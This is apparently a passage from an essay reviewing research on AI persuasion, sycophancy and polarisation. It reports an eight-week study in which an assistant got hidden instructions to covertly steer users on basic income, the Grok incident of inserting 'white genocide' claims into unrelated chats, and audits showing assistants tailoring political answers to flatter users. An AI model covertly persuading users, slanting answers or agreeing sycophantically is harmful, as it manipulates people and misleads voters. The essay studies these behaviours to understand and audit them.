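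But belief in the conspiracies still rose. Even without the instruction, most of what GPT-4o said in support of them was accurate, and the most accurate quarter of these conversations raised belief by about 11 points. An AI can mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context. Tobacco companies did something similar when they paid for accurate research into causes of disease other than smoking.

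Suppose there are ten true arguments for free school lunches and ten true arguments against. Karim, an invented voter, has not heard any of them. If he did, he would give each argument in favour a weight of +2 and each argument against a weight of −3. His opinion is the weighted sum of the arguments he has heard, as in expectancy-value theory, or their average if that is how people combine them:

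| What Karim hears | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|
| All twenty arguments | 20 − 30 = −10 | −0.5 |
| Five for | +10 | +2.0 |
| Five for and five against | 10 − 15 = −5 | −0.5 |
| Ten for and five against | 20 − 15 = +5 | +0.3 |

If Karim knew everything, he would oppose the lunches. An assistant makes him a supporter by giving him five accurate arguments in favour. In the last row he hears both sides, but he still supports the lunches because one side gave him twice as many arguments. A group with a faster AI could gain this sort of advantage without lying.

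### When someone argues the other side

The political scientists Dennis Chong and Jamie Druckman tested how people respond to competing frames, which are ways of presenting an issue that emphasise different considerations. In one experiment in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), participants read about an extremist group's request to hold a rally, presented as a matter of free speech, public safety, or both. A strong frame on its own moved opinion towards its side, but two strong frames on opposite sides largely cancelled each other out. Strong frames also had more influence than weak ones, even when people saw the weak ones more often.

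Competition may therefore limit what a side can gain by repeating itself. But Chong and Druckman identified strong frames by asking other people how effective the frames seemed. This measures perceived strength rather than soundness, so their experiments do not show that competition favours the truth.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested that more directly. They asked people about unfamiliar scientific and technical subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Some participants then read a debate in which one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the right answer and another defended the wrong one. The share of these participants who chose the right answer rose from 41% to 58%. Other participants questioned a single AI that defended the right answer in half of the sessions and the wrong answer in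 the other half. Their accuracy did not improve (51% before and 49% after).

This fits the conspiracy experiments. If a single advocate is equally persuasive whether it is right or wrong, it will mislead about as many people as it corrects. An opponent can point out an invented fact or supply a missing one. Still, 42% of people chose the wrong answer after the debate, and the statistical evidence for the improvement was only moderate.

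Hearing both sides can also drive people apart when they disagree about whom to trust. Freeborn and colleagues describe polls taken before and after the 2018 Senate hearing in which Christine Blasey Ford accused Brett Kavanaugh, a Supreme Court nominee, of sexual assault. The share of Americans who were unsure whom to believe fell from 42% to 22%. Afterwards, 73% of Democrats believed Ford and 74% of Republicans believed Kavanaugh, though only one of these majorities could be right about whether the assault happened.

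They also analysed more than 3,000 discussions on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. Replies that conceded a point were more likely to change someone's mind, while replies that relied on logic and evidence were slightly less likely to. This counts a little against the third premise. But people may find more to concede to someone who already half agrees with them, and that person may be easier to persuade anyway.

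### Facts and values

Questions about science and conspiracy theories have right answers, but many political disputes do not. Goel contrasts the claim that immigrants commit more crime than citizens, which evidence can refute, with the view that there is too much immigration. That view may depend on how much someone cares about fairness, national identity or culture.

Even if true claims were more persuasive, that would not settle disputes about values, because people can agree on a policy's consequences and still value them differently, as Anna and Ben did with free school lunches. The dispute over the rally is similar, because free speech and public safety both matter and fact-checking cannot determine which matters more.

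Arguments about values can still be better or worse. Someone who opposes free school lunches because parents should provide for their own children, but supports free school buses, has to explain the difference. A good explanation would make the position consistent, but opponents may have a consistent position too.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that on subjective questions, models argued more persuasively for positions that matched their prior beliefs, as measured by the researchers. If so, a debate between two copies of the same model could favour one side even when the question has no correct answer.

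### Is it healthy to be open to AI persuasion?

In *Language models are persuasive* (2025), the psychologist Tom Stafford says he thinks the experiments are good news about human rationality. He thinks AI persuades people as other people do, with evidence and arguments rather than secret psychological tricks. This openness to evidence also makes it possible for AI to talk people out of false beliefs.

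Stafford also expects the harm to be limited. Anyone an AI persuades will probably hear the other side as well, and people will stop trusting an AI that keeps lying to them. He points out that people have been able to fill books with lies for thousands of years. He thinks the advantage will go to whoever's case best fits the truth, as long as conversation, the media, fact-checkers and events keep exposing falsehoods. But he acknowledges that rival groups might invent facts or take over the institutions that produce them.

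This argument is weakest in its claim that people will learn to distrust a dishonest AI. Jones and colleagues had each participant talk with the same AI about five puzzles. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, an AI that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so a record of bad advice did not make the AI less persuasive. In the first conspiracy experiment, people's trust in AI rose slightly more after it had misled them than after it had debunked their theory.

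Politics seldom provides such quick feedback. A voter who accepts a false claim about the minimum wage may never find out that it was false, and even if the policy fails, she can blame something else. Corrections worked well in the conspiracy experiments, but they came minutes later from an AI that had read the whole conversation and had instructions to rebut every false claim. Outside an experiment, a voter would usually have to suspect a problem before asking for a correction.

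## How much AI persuasion happens in ordinary use?

Most experiments on AI persuasion pay people to discuss a political issue with an AI that has instructions to change their minds. Outside an experiment, someone who opens an assistant to plan a holiday may never mention politics. The effect on a whole population therefore depends on how many people the AI reaches as well as how far it moves them:

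population effect = share of people reached × average effect on those reached

Suppose a company wants its assistant to make the public more favourable to free school lunches. A full conversation about the lunches moves a user's opinion by 10 points, but only 2% of users have one, so average opinion rises by 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 points. A passing remark moves opinion by only half a point, but the assistant can slip one into its conversations with 60% of users, which raises the average by 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 points. Passing remarks raise average opinion more, despite their smaller effect on each user, because they reach 30 times as many people.

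In the best test so far, eight weeks of passing remarks barely changed people's opinions. The remarks failed to reach many people, but also had little effect on those they did reach.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built an AI assistant for *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. Participants could import their instructions and preferences from the assistant they already used. They spent four weeks getting used to the new one, and earned money for tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims.

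In August 2026, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 participants into three groups for the next eight weeks:

- 1,422 people used an assistant with hidden instructions to argue against their view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions attached.
- 1,106 people used the ordinary assistant.
- 632 people used the ordinary assistant and then, during the final survey, had one conversation in which an AI openly argued against their view on basic income.

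The hidden instructions told the assistant to mention basic income at most once in a conversation, in one or two sentences, and only when the conversation had already touched on a related topic such as jobs, taxes or automation.

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive effect, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Persuasive effect on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
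| Effect on a yes-or-no vote for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical length of the sentences about basic income | 54 words per conversation | 212 words |

The single overt conversation had about ten times the effect of the eight weeks of covert persuasion. The covert effect was so small that its margin of error just includes zero, and none of the seven weekly surveys detected any effect.

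### Why the remarks did so little

The assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and 40% of the group never saw a mention. Five weeks in, only a third had seen one, so the researchers added an economics story to every participant's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. They estimate that reaching 60% of the group would otherwise have taken another 11 weeks.

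But low exposure explains only part of the result. If only the 60% who saw a mention changed their opinions, the average effect on them was 0.034 ÷ 0.60, or about 0.06 standard deviations, which is a sixth of the effect of the overt conversation. Low exposure therefore accounts for a factor of 1.7 in the tenfold gap, and the weakness of the remarks for a factor of about six. Velez and colleagues put the effect slightly higher, at 0.068, because they count only people who met an argument for the assigned side, a share that the hidden instructions raised by 51 percentage points.

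The researchers used participants' conversations from the first four weeks to predict how many openings to persuade each person the assistant would get. The third of participants with the most predicted openings went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but opinions in the first group moved no further than in the second.

The remarks may have been too short. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed an AI down, it made fewer claims and persuaded less, and a two-sentence remark has room for even fewer claims. The effect may also have faded between remarks. The covert effect was 0.10 standard deviations among people who had a conversation with an opening for basic income in the day before the final survey, and 0.06 among those who had one in the week before. The researchers did not plan this comparison in advance, and people who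 talk about money the day before a survey may differ from those who don't.

### When people did discuss the subject

An earlier test on the same platform suggests that hidden instructions can work if people discuss the subject. During the first four weeks, Velez and colleagues instructed the assistant to tell some participants that social media is good for mental health and to give the others a balanced account. They then paid all the participants to discuss social media with it.

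Among the 2,922 people who answered questions afterwards, those who had heard the one-sided case were 0.17 standard deviations more favourable to social media. The difference was 0.10 three weeks later and 0.03 at the end of the study, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The initial effect was five times that of the remarks about basic income, even though the comparison group also heard about the benefits of social media. The assistant could persuade people secretly, but it was much less persuasive when it had to wait for a chance to raise the topic and then move on.

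### Would a company do better?

Several features of the experiment probably made covert persuasion easier than usual. Few Americans have firm opinions on basic income, and politicians from both parties have backed similar ideas. Participants also earned $4 for each week they had at least ten conversations, so they may have used the assistant more than they otherwise would. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on a more divisive issue or in a prominent election.

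A determined company might also have advantages that the researchers lacked. It could train its model to be persuasive instead of only adding instructions, or have the assistant draw on biased sources. Its users might have relied on it for years, whereas the study's participants had used theirs for a month and knew that they might be exposed to persuasive information. The 4,423 participants, enrolled from nearly five million invited voters, were also more Democratic and more politically engaged than voters in general.

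The experiment is therefore good evidence that a company could not swing public opinion on an issue just by adding a paragraph to its assistant's instructions. It provides less evidence about what a company could do by slanting its assistant's answers on many issues for years. An effect of one percentage point, if real, could still decide a close election.

### The risk of getting caught

A company could reach more people by having its assistant raise a political subject even in unrelated conversations, but users would notice. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about other subjects, including baseball and sinus treatments. This quickly became a public embarrassment for xAI, which blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions.

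Subtler steering is harder to notice. In the basic income experiment, people in the covert group were 0.13 standard deviations more inclined to say that the assistant was trying to persuade them, compared with 1.55 for the overt conversation. The covert group was also slightly less willing to recommend the assistant or keep using it, and Velez and colleagues argue that the risk of losing customers would deter companies from steering users this way. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because the covert group trusted the assistant about as much as everyone else did and sent about as many messages, though the weekly payments may have hidden a drop in use. A company that badly wanted a policy to pass might also accept a small loss of goodwill.

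Outside audits may be a better deterrent, because an assistant can only persuade people through what it tells them. Auditors can ask it the same questions every week to see whether its answers change. The Grok example is weak evidence of how often steering happens, because the public only learns about attempts that someone detects.

### How many people ask AI about politics?

An assistant has the most opportunity to persuade when the user brings up politics. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote in the midterms* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. He asked it to list every race, told it his political beliefs and asked where the candidates stood on immigration.

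Estimates of how many people use AI for election information vary widely. In mid-October 2026, 8% of American adults told Pew Research Center that they were using chatbots to find information about that year's elections (*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*, 2026). A few weeks earlier, 21% told AP-NORC that they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) cites a figure of 40% from the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center.

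Much of this variation probably comes from differences in the questions. Pew counted people who were using chatbots at the time, while AP-NORC also counted those who only planned to use AI. AP-NORC asked about "AI", which some people may take to include the summaries at the top of search results.

Broad questions also produce higher figures. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections*, a survey of 1,000 adults in March 2026, about 56% said they never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics, which leaves about 44% who did. The uses they reported included checking something they had heard, which many people might not think of as political research. Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact check* cites a Rainey Center poll in which only 9% of voters said they had ever used AI tools to learn about politics or make a decision as a voter.

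In August 2025, 2% of Americans said they often got news from chatbots, 7% said sometimes and 16% said rarely, according to Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*. The share who got news from chatbots could therefore be accurately reported as 9% or 25%, depending on whether those who answered "rarely" are included.

Fewer people use AI to decide whom to vote for. In the AP-NORC poll, 10% had done so or planned to. CSIS's *Will LLMs Help or Hinder the Democratic Process?* reports that in Britain, 9% used AI for political information and 4.5% for help deciding how to vote, though 14.1% said they would be open to such help in future.

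Records of actual conversations avoid the problem of wording. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, which analysed data from Anthropic, found that politics made up about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in April and May 2026, about the same as home furnishing. Only 3% of the political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. In states that held primary elections in May, politics' share of conversations rose by about 20%. Velez and colleagues cite later figures from Anthropic, in which elections and voting made up 0.51% of conversations in late September, and conversations that touched more broadly on politics, public policy or social issues made up 5.75%.

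These small shares are compatible with the surveys, because the surveys count people while the records count conversations. Someone who talks to an assistant ten times a week has about 520 conversations a year. If 0.5% are about politics, that is two or three a year, enough for her to answer yes to most of the survey questions. But Claude's users may not be typical. In Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues' *Americans and AI 2026*, 6% of American adults said they used Claude, compared with 44% for ChatGPT.

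Velez and colleagues suspect that people who raise politics with a chatbot are mostly the politically engaged, whose opinions are hard to change. That may be true of national issues, but several voters told NPR that they relied on chatbots for minor races that get little news coverage, where even an engaged voter may know almost nothing. Since AI's advantage over human persuaders is larger among people who know little about an issue, a slanted assistant may matter most in these conversations.

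### Persuasion without a political conversation

AI can also influence people who never discuss politics with it, for example by helping them write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that suggested text favouring one side. These participants' posts leaned towards that side, and so did their opinions in a survey afterwards.

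People in the Swedish choice-blindness experiments also moved towards answers they had argued for but never given. Someone who accepts a suggested sentence is making the argument herself, so she may be less likely to see it as an attempt to persuade her. But the researchers chose the subject and measured opinions straight after the task. In ordinary use, a slanted writing assistant would influence political opinions only when people wrote about politics, and most emails are about other things.

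Search engines probably reach far more people than chatbots do. Gottfried and colleagues found that 60% of American adults read the AI summaries that appear above search results, while 13% used chatbots to get news. In Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, 15% of voters said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates. Anchor Change reports that 62% planned to use Google Search for this, and many of them will have read an AI summary without deciding to consult an AI.

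It is harder to say how far a slanted summary would move voters. The short AI messages in the 2025 British experiments moved opinion by at least six points, but they were written to persuade, and participants had to read them. A search summary is usually shorter and sits above links to other sources, and readers may only glance at it. But they have just asked the question it answers, whereas the covert assistant had to wait for a chance to raise the subject. If 40% of voters read a slanted summary and it moved them by half a point, average opinion would move by 0.2 points, as much as if 2% of voters had a conversation that moved them by ten points.

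## Do AI assistants give everyone the same arguments?

Slanted AI summaries move average public opinion only if most people see the same slant. If Democrats and Republicans each see summaries that favour their own party, the average may stay the same while the gap between the parties grows. The effect of assistants on polarisation therefore depends on whether people who disagree get the same answers.

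### The case for convergence

In *Pro-social media*, the journalist Dylan Matthews distinguishes between media that make people's views of reality diverge and media that make them converge. The printing press divided sixteenth-century Europe partly because readers could compare texts and notice contradictions. American network television had the opposite effect, since in the mid-1960s 90% of the televisions in use at dinner time were tuned to one of three similar newscasts. Matthews thinks social media works like the printing press and AI assistants work like network television.

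Matthews's main example is the killing of Renee Good by an immigration officer in Minneapolis. People on X asked Grok whether she had been trying to run the officer over. Grok answered that she had not, which annoyed many conservatives. Claude, GPT and Gemini gave similar answers. Matthews attributes the similarity to the models being trained on much the same text.

In his March 2026 essay *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*, the philosopher Dan Williams argues that language models are "a technocratising force" because they shift influence back towards experts (quoted in Roper, 2026, *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*). He also thinks people will accept expert opinion more readily from a machine, since human experts can seem condescending.

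The argument has four premises:

1. Assistants give similar answers to everyone.
2. The answers lean towards expert or moderate positions.
3. People do not simply pick an assistant that agrees with them.
4. The answers change what people think.

Experiments strongly support the fourth premise when an AI is used to persuade, but there is less evidence about ordinary answers. In a Yale-led study reported by PsyPost, unintended slant in AI answers about history influenced people's political beliefs.

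### The same questions from 160 accounts

Days before the 2026 midterms, the Algorithms+Elections Project at Princeton recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent the same political questions from each person's account four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Repeating the questions under the same setting showed how much the answers vary by chance. Two AI judges rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans) without knowing whether memory was on.

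Answers with memory differed from answers without it by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers without memory differed from each other. On average, memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party, or slightly less than a tenth of a point on the judges' scale. If the shift was equal for both parties, memory moved the answers given to Democrats and Republicans about 0.2 standard deviations further apart.

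Some individual answers changed much more. A Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy got a neutral answer with memory off, but with memory on got one rated −3 that recommended the Democratic candidate. Memory could also remove a slant. An Ohio Republican worried about drug prices got an answer that favoured the Democrats (−1.5) without memory and a neutral one with it. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice made an outright recommendation. The slant seemed to come from what ChatGPT emphasised, since its sources and tone hardly changed.

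In an earlier test, *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) set up ChatGPT accounts with typical Republican or Democratic opinions. The answers differed in emphasis. The Republican account's answers mentioned "economy" and "local" more often, and the Democratic account's mentioned "democracy" and "global" more often.

The Princeton results are preliminary, but they are good evidence for the first premise because they come from real accounts with real histories. They may understate how much answers vary, because the researchers worded everyone's questions. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found that models also mimic the ideology in a question's vocabulary and assumptions. Someone who asks about "illegal aliens" may therefore get a different answer from someone who asks about "undocumented immigrants", even if the assistant has no memory of either person.

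### Users who reveal their politics first

Tailoring can be much stronger when people tell the assistant what they think. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems. In most of them, the scripted user discussed a topic for seven messages and revealed a randomly assigned view. The user then asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer.

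Two AI judges decided whether each answer took a position and, if so, scored it. On abortion, the scale ran from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases):

| System | Answers that took no position | Average position for different groups of users, when it took one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.8 to 8.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.1 to 8.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.7 to 8.4 |
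| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.1 to 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Mostly moderate |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | None |

GPT-5.5 gave liberals strongly pro-choice answers and strong conservatives a compromise. Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strong conservatives but only 3% of those to everyone else. Scoring refusals to take a position as 5 out of 10 would make most of these systems look centrist and hide how differently they treated different users.

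An assistant that refuses to take a side may still not have given the user a balanced case. DeepSeek declined to say whether abortion should be legal, but it had already replied to the user's opinions. Its replies to the last opinion averaged 2.9 for strong conservatives and 6.9 for strong liberals.

On climate change, GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral gave almost everyone the scientific consensus. Gemma did too when it took a position, but it took none in nearly half of its answers to sceptics. Grok scored 9.6 out of 10 for agreement with the consensus when the user had revealed nothing, but 6.8 with strong sceptics. All six condemned Nazism, even to a sympathiser, and adapted to the user's taste about pineapple on pizza. Timoneda concludes that the systems can tailor their answers on any subject, and that developers decide where to allow it.

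Other audits also find widespread tailoring:

- La Banca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence acts as an 'ideological chameleon' and may deepen political polarization*, reports that researchers at the State University of Campinas in Brazil tested 21 models, and that all of them shifted towards the user's bias.
- Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, found that 13 models shifted when they knew only a label for the user's identity and no opinions.
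- *AI Pandering* (2026) had AI-driven users talk to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, elections and vaccines. The chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations, and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts.
- Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, found that arguing with a model has more effect than asking it a question. Llama 4 Maverick was sycophantic on 34% of topics when the user asked directly and on 95% when the user argued.

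These results count the models or conversations that shift, so they show how common tailoring is but not how large the shifts are. The Princeton shift was real but very small. The Princeton questions were mostly about candidates and current events, whereas Timoneda's scripted users announced their own verdict on abortion and then demanded one from the model. Matthews expects most people to ask short questions with little context. If so, the Princeton figures are the better guide to what most people see. The scripted conversations are a better guide for the minority who argue about politics with an assistant at length.

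### A filter inside the conversation

Sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter its user, probably explains much of this tailoring. It comes partly from how companies train assistants. People rank several answers to the same prompt, and companies train a second model to predict those rankings. They then train the assistant to produce answers that this model scores highly. Because people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the assistant learns to agree with users.

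A sycophantic assistant can write new arguments to suit each user, whereas a social media feed can only select from what other people have written. Irene, who supports free school lunches, missed the audit of their cost because a post about it was too far down her feed. An assistant could tell her about the audit and describe the overspending as a first-year problem, then tell an opponent that the same audit proves the scheme is out of control. Both would know about the overspending, but each would have a different argument about what it means.

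Irene would also have no way of noticing, because nobody else sees her conversation. But she could ask the assistant for the best case against the lunches and read it seconds later. The Campinas researchers recommend doing this, though it only works if people want to hear the other side.

It is less clear that sycophancy makes people more extreme. Rathje and colleagues (2025) studied its effect on attitude extremity and overconfidence on four highly polarised political issues. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports that standard models did not change people's attitudes in that study, but that models made explicitly sycophantic, or explicitly the opposite, sometimes did.

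Conlon and Schwardmann ran a broader experiment with 1,500 people and 30 decisions, such as how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger and whether to support a public policy. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then chatted with an AI before deciding. The AI was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the participant's initial leaning than against it. Yet the conversations brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Conlon and Schwardmann had also asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the AI to move people further apart.

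An AI that favours everyone's own side can bring people together if its arguments are less one-sided than the ones they already know. Suppose Leila supports free school lunches and Marcus opposes them. The assistant gives each of them five new arguments for their own side and three for the other, a ratio close to the one in the experiment:

| | Knew before | Knows afterwards | Sum of arguments | Average of arguments |
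|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leila | 9 for, 1 against | 14 for, 4 against | +8 → +10 | +0.80 → +0.56 |
| Marcus | 1 for, 9 against | 4 for, 14 against | −8 → −10 | −0.80 → −0.56 |

If people average the arguments they know, as Zaller and Feldman assumed, Leila and Marcus move closer together. If people add them up instead, as in expectancy-value theory, the two move further apart after the same conversations. But averaging would also make some people slightly less moderate. Someone who began with five arguments for and four against would become more favourable, moving from 0.11 to 0.18.

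Conlon and Schwardmann suggest another explanation: people expect an AI to flatter them, so they discount what it says. This fits their finding that people who used AI at least weekly converged more. It also fits their finding that convergence weakened when they made the AI more sycophantic than people were used to, although participants still did not end up further apart than those who had no chat.

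Most of these decisions were about money or unfamiliar problems, and participants had formed their leanings minutes earlier, so people may respond differently on abortion. The experiment also does not rule out that users gradually become more confident through what Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths, quoted in CJR, call a "feedback loop".

### Towards experts or towards the middle?

The best-known evidence for the second premise is the journalist John Burn-Murdoch's Financial Times analysis, *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, which used answers about policy and society from the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey. He found that Grok nudged people towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek nudged them towards the centre-left. On average, all four moved people with extreme views towards more moderate ones, even when the models had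 information about the user's politics. They also almost never agreed with conspiracy theories about rigged elections or vaccines and autism, which are over-represented on social media.

No real people changed their minds in this analysis. As James Rosen-Birch explains in UnHerd (2026), Burn-Murdoch had AI models play the users, told half of them what to believe on the basis of the survey, and had them discuss politics with each chatbot. He then calculated each user's new opinion like this:

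new opinion = 0.8 × old opinion + 0.2 × chatbot's answer

This formula makes convergence almost inevitable. For two users who start at 10 and 90 on a scale from 0 to 100, it gives:

| Chatbot's answers to the two users | New opinions | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 45 to both | 17 and 81 | 64 |
| 30 and 60 | 14 and 84 | 70 |
| 10 and 90 | 10 and 90 | 80 |

Even the fairly sycophantic chatbot in the second row narrows the gap. The gap stays the same only if the chatbot agrees completely with each user, and grows only if its answers are further apart than the users' own views. The analysis therefore provides evidence about where chatbots' answers lie, but assumes that people move towards them.

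Rosen-Birch objects that the 20% weight has no good basis. Burn-Murdoch cited Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, but those researchers had instructed the AI to persuade. Rosen-Birch also doubts that an AI model can stand in for a person, since models tend to be agreeable. The formula limits this problem by fixing how far each simulated user's opinion moves. A bigger concern is whether the simulated users talked to the chatbots as real people would.

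The blog post *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), on From Arse to Elbow, questions what counts as moderate. After an exchange with Burn-Murdoch, its author concluded that the survey questions accentuated differences between the parties so much that the "far left" position was roughly Barack Obama's. The post also points out that expert opinion can differ from the middle ground. On climate change, for example, the expert position in Timoneda's audit was 10 out of 10, so an assistant that moved everyone to 5 would leave them with a moderate but wrong view.

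Comparisons of chatbots' answers do not show a consistent pull towards the centre either. AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* reports a Washington Post test of six models, in which GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers to political questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in more than 90%. Researchers at the University of Copenhagen (2026) found that chatbots tend to favour certain parties when Danes ask whom to vote for. Timoneda describes a study in which most models leaned left on political questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referendums, so the apparent slant depends partly on the test.

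To agree with experts, AI assistants also have to get facts right. *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (The Star, 2026) reports on a test of four chatbots using more than 3,100 questions. Nearly 36% of answers about elections contained a factual error, and for Grok the figure was nearly 52%. Biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while those from Grok mostly leaned right.

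The second premise is therefore strongest for questions with a well-established factual answer. On abortion or taxation, experts can describe the consequences of a policy but cannot settle how much each one matters. And if an assistant moved everyone equally far to the left, the distance between the parties would stay the same.

### Do partisans choose different assistants?

Most people who ask AI about politics currently seem to use the same product, ChatGPT. Evertune's *What AI models are saying to voters ahead of the midterms* draws on a panel of more than 150 million conversations and reports that between 70% and 85% of people who asked about Republicans, Democrats or the midterms used ChatGPT. Evertune sells analysis of AI answers, and its panel may not represent the public, but ChatGPT's lead is large.

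Supporters of different parties differ somewhat in which assistants they use, and Burn-Murdoch found the same pull towards the centre after adjusting for this. The difference does not show that people choose an assistant for its politics. Many television viewers choose a partisan channel for reasons other than its slant, and people presumably choose an assistant mainly because it is free or because their employer pays for it. They may also see no need to look for one closer to their own views. CJR describes interviews in which all 20 participants preferred AI to going directly to a news publisher, partly because they thought AI was less biased.

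If partisans did choose different assistants, they could hear very different arguments. When GPT-5.5 took a position on abortion with strong conservatives, its answers averaged 4.8 out of 10, compared with less than 1 for Grok 4.3. PsyPost reports a study in which models tended to reflect their creators' ideologies. Yet the AInauten summary suggests that even chatbots with a conservative brand do not reliably take the conservative side, so partisans looking for a chatbot that agrees with them might not find one.

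The political positions in an assistant's answers can also change between versions, even when its users' views don't. Timoneda compared Grok 3, tested in February 2026, with Grok 4.3, tested in July. When Grok 3 took a position on abortion, it agreed with both liberals and conservatives. Grok 4.3 still agreed with conservatives but gave strong liberals answers averaging between 3.9 and 4.7. With refusals scored as neutral, the overall average fell only slightly, from 5.1 to 4.7.

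People would have less reason to switch assistants if theirs already agreed with them, and companies might compete to make their assistants agree more. From Arse to Elbow argues that they have a commercial reason to do so, because few people will keep using a tool that tells them they are wrong. But Conlon and Schwardmann found little sign that competition is making assistants more sycophantic. Their participants enjoyed the more sycophantic AI less, found it less useful and were somewhat less willing to use it again. When the researchers sent the experiment's opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones. People may already be getting about as much agreement as they want.

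### When everyone relies on the same source

Suppose the convergence thesis is right, and a hundred people get the same answer from one assistant, which has a 10% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, all hundred people are wrong, and none of them can correct the others. If they had used a hundred independent sources of the same quality, about ten people would usually be wrong, and the other ninety could correct them. The average number of mistakes before any correction is the same in both cases.

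A shared slant can also spread through text that people think of as their own. Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2026), in *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds*, report that language models consistently changed the direction of social media posts on contested topics, even when told to preserve the meaning. A small change that hardly matters in one post could, if repeated across millions, make a view look more popular than it is.

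Matthews acknowledges that the television consensus he compares AI to was narrow and often wrong. In 1961, CBS fired the reporter Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging segregation in the South. A few years later, the same opinions were acceptable on air. From Arse to Elbow argues that AI assistants will likewise marginalise some of today's fringe opinions before they turn out to be right.

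Variety also matters because people learn from one another. According to persuasive arguments theory, discussion changes opinions only when group members bring different arguments. If Leila, Marcus and all their friends get the same eight arguments from the same assistant, they may agree more, but they will have little to teach each other. They would have to learn any argument the assistant leaves out some other way.

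Williams concedes part of this. From Arse to Elbow quotes him calling experts "often biased, partisan, and simply annoying" and accepting that sycophancy and personalisation "introduce genuine biases" into what assistants tell people. But he argues that assistants should be compared with the newspapers, channels and feeds people use now, and he expects them to be much more reliable than most of those, even with some sycophancy. That is plausible for someone who now gets medical advice from conspiracy videos, but less convincing for someone who would stop reading several good newspapers that disagree with one another because one assistant can summarise them all.

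## Can conversation with an AI reduce polarisation?

Ordinary assistants affect polarisation only as a side effect of answering questions, but researchers have also built chatbots specifically to reduce it. Some try to persuade people to take more moderate views, some ask people to explain their own views, some debate with them, and some pose as supporters of a particular party.

Most of these conversations reduced some form of polarisation immediately afterwards, but the effects were small and many soon faded. Changing people's opinions often did little to reduce their dislike of opponents, and one chatbot reduced that dislike without changing opinions. Some experiments measured dislike between parties (affective polarisation), while others asked how people felt about anyone who disagreed with them on the issue. "Hostility" here covers both.

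### Arguing people towards the middle

Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, asked 811 Americans how much the United States should support Ukraine, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (whatever it takes to win). The midpoint, 4, meant keeping support at its current level, and Walter excluded anyone who chose it. Some participants then talked for up to six minutes with a GPT-4o chatbot that tried to move them towards 4. It had one set of fact-checked arguments for people who wanted less support and another for people who wanted more. The control group discussed Ukraine with a chatbot instructed to make them feel validated in their opinions.

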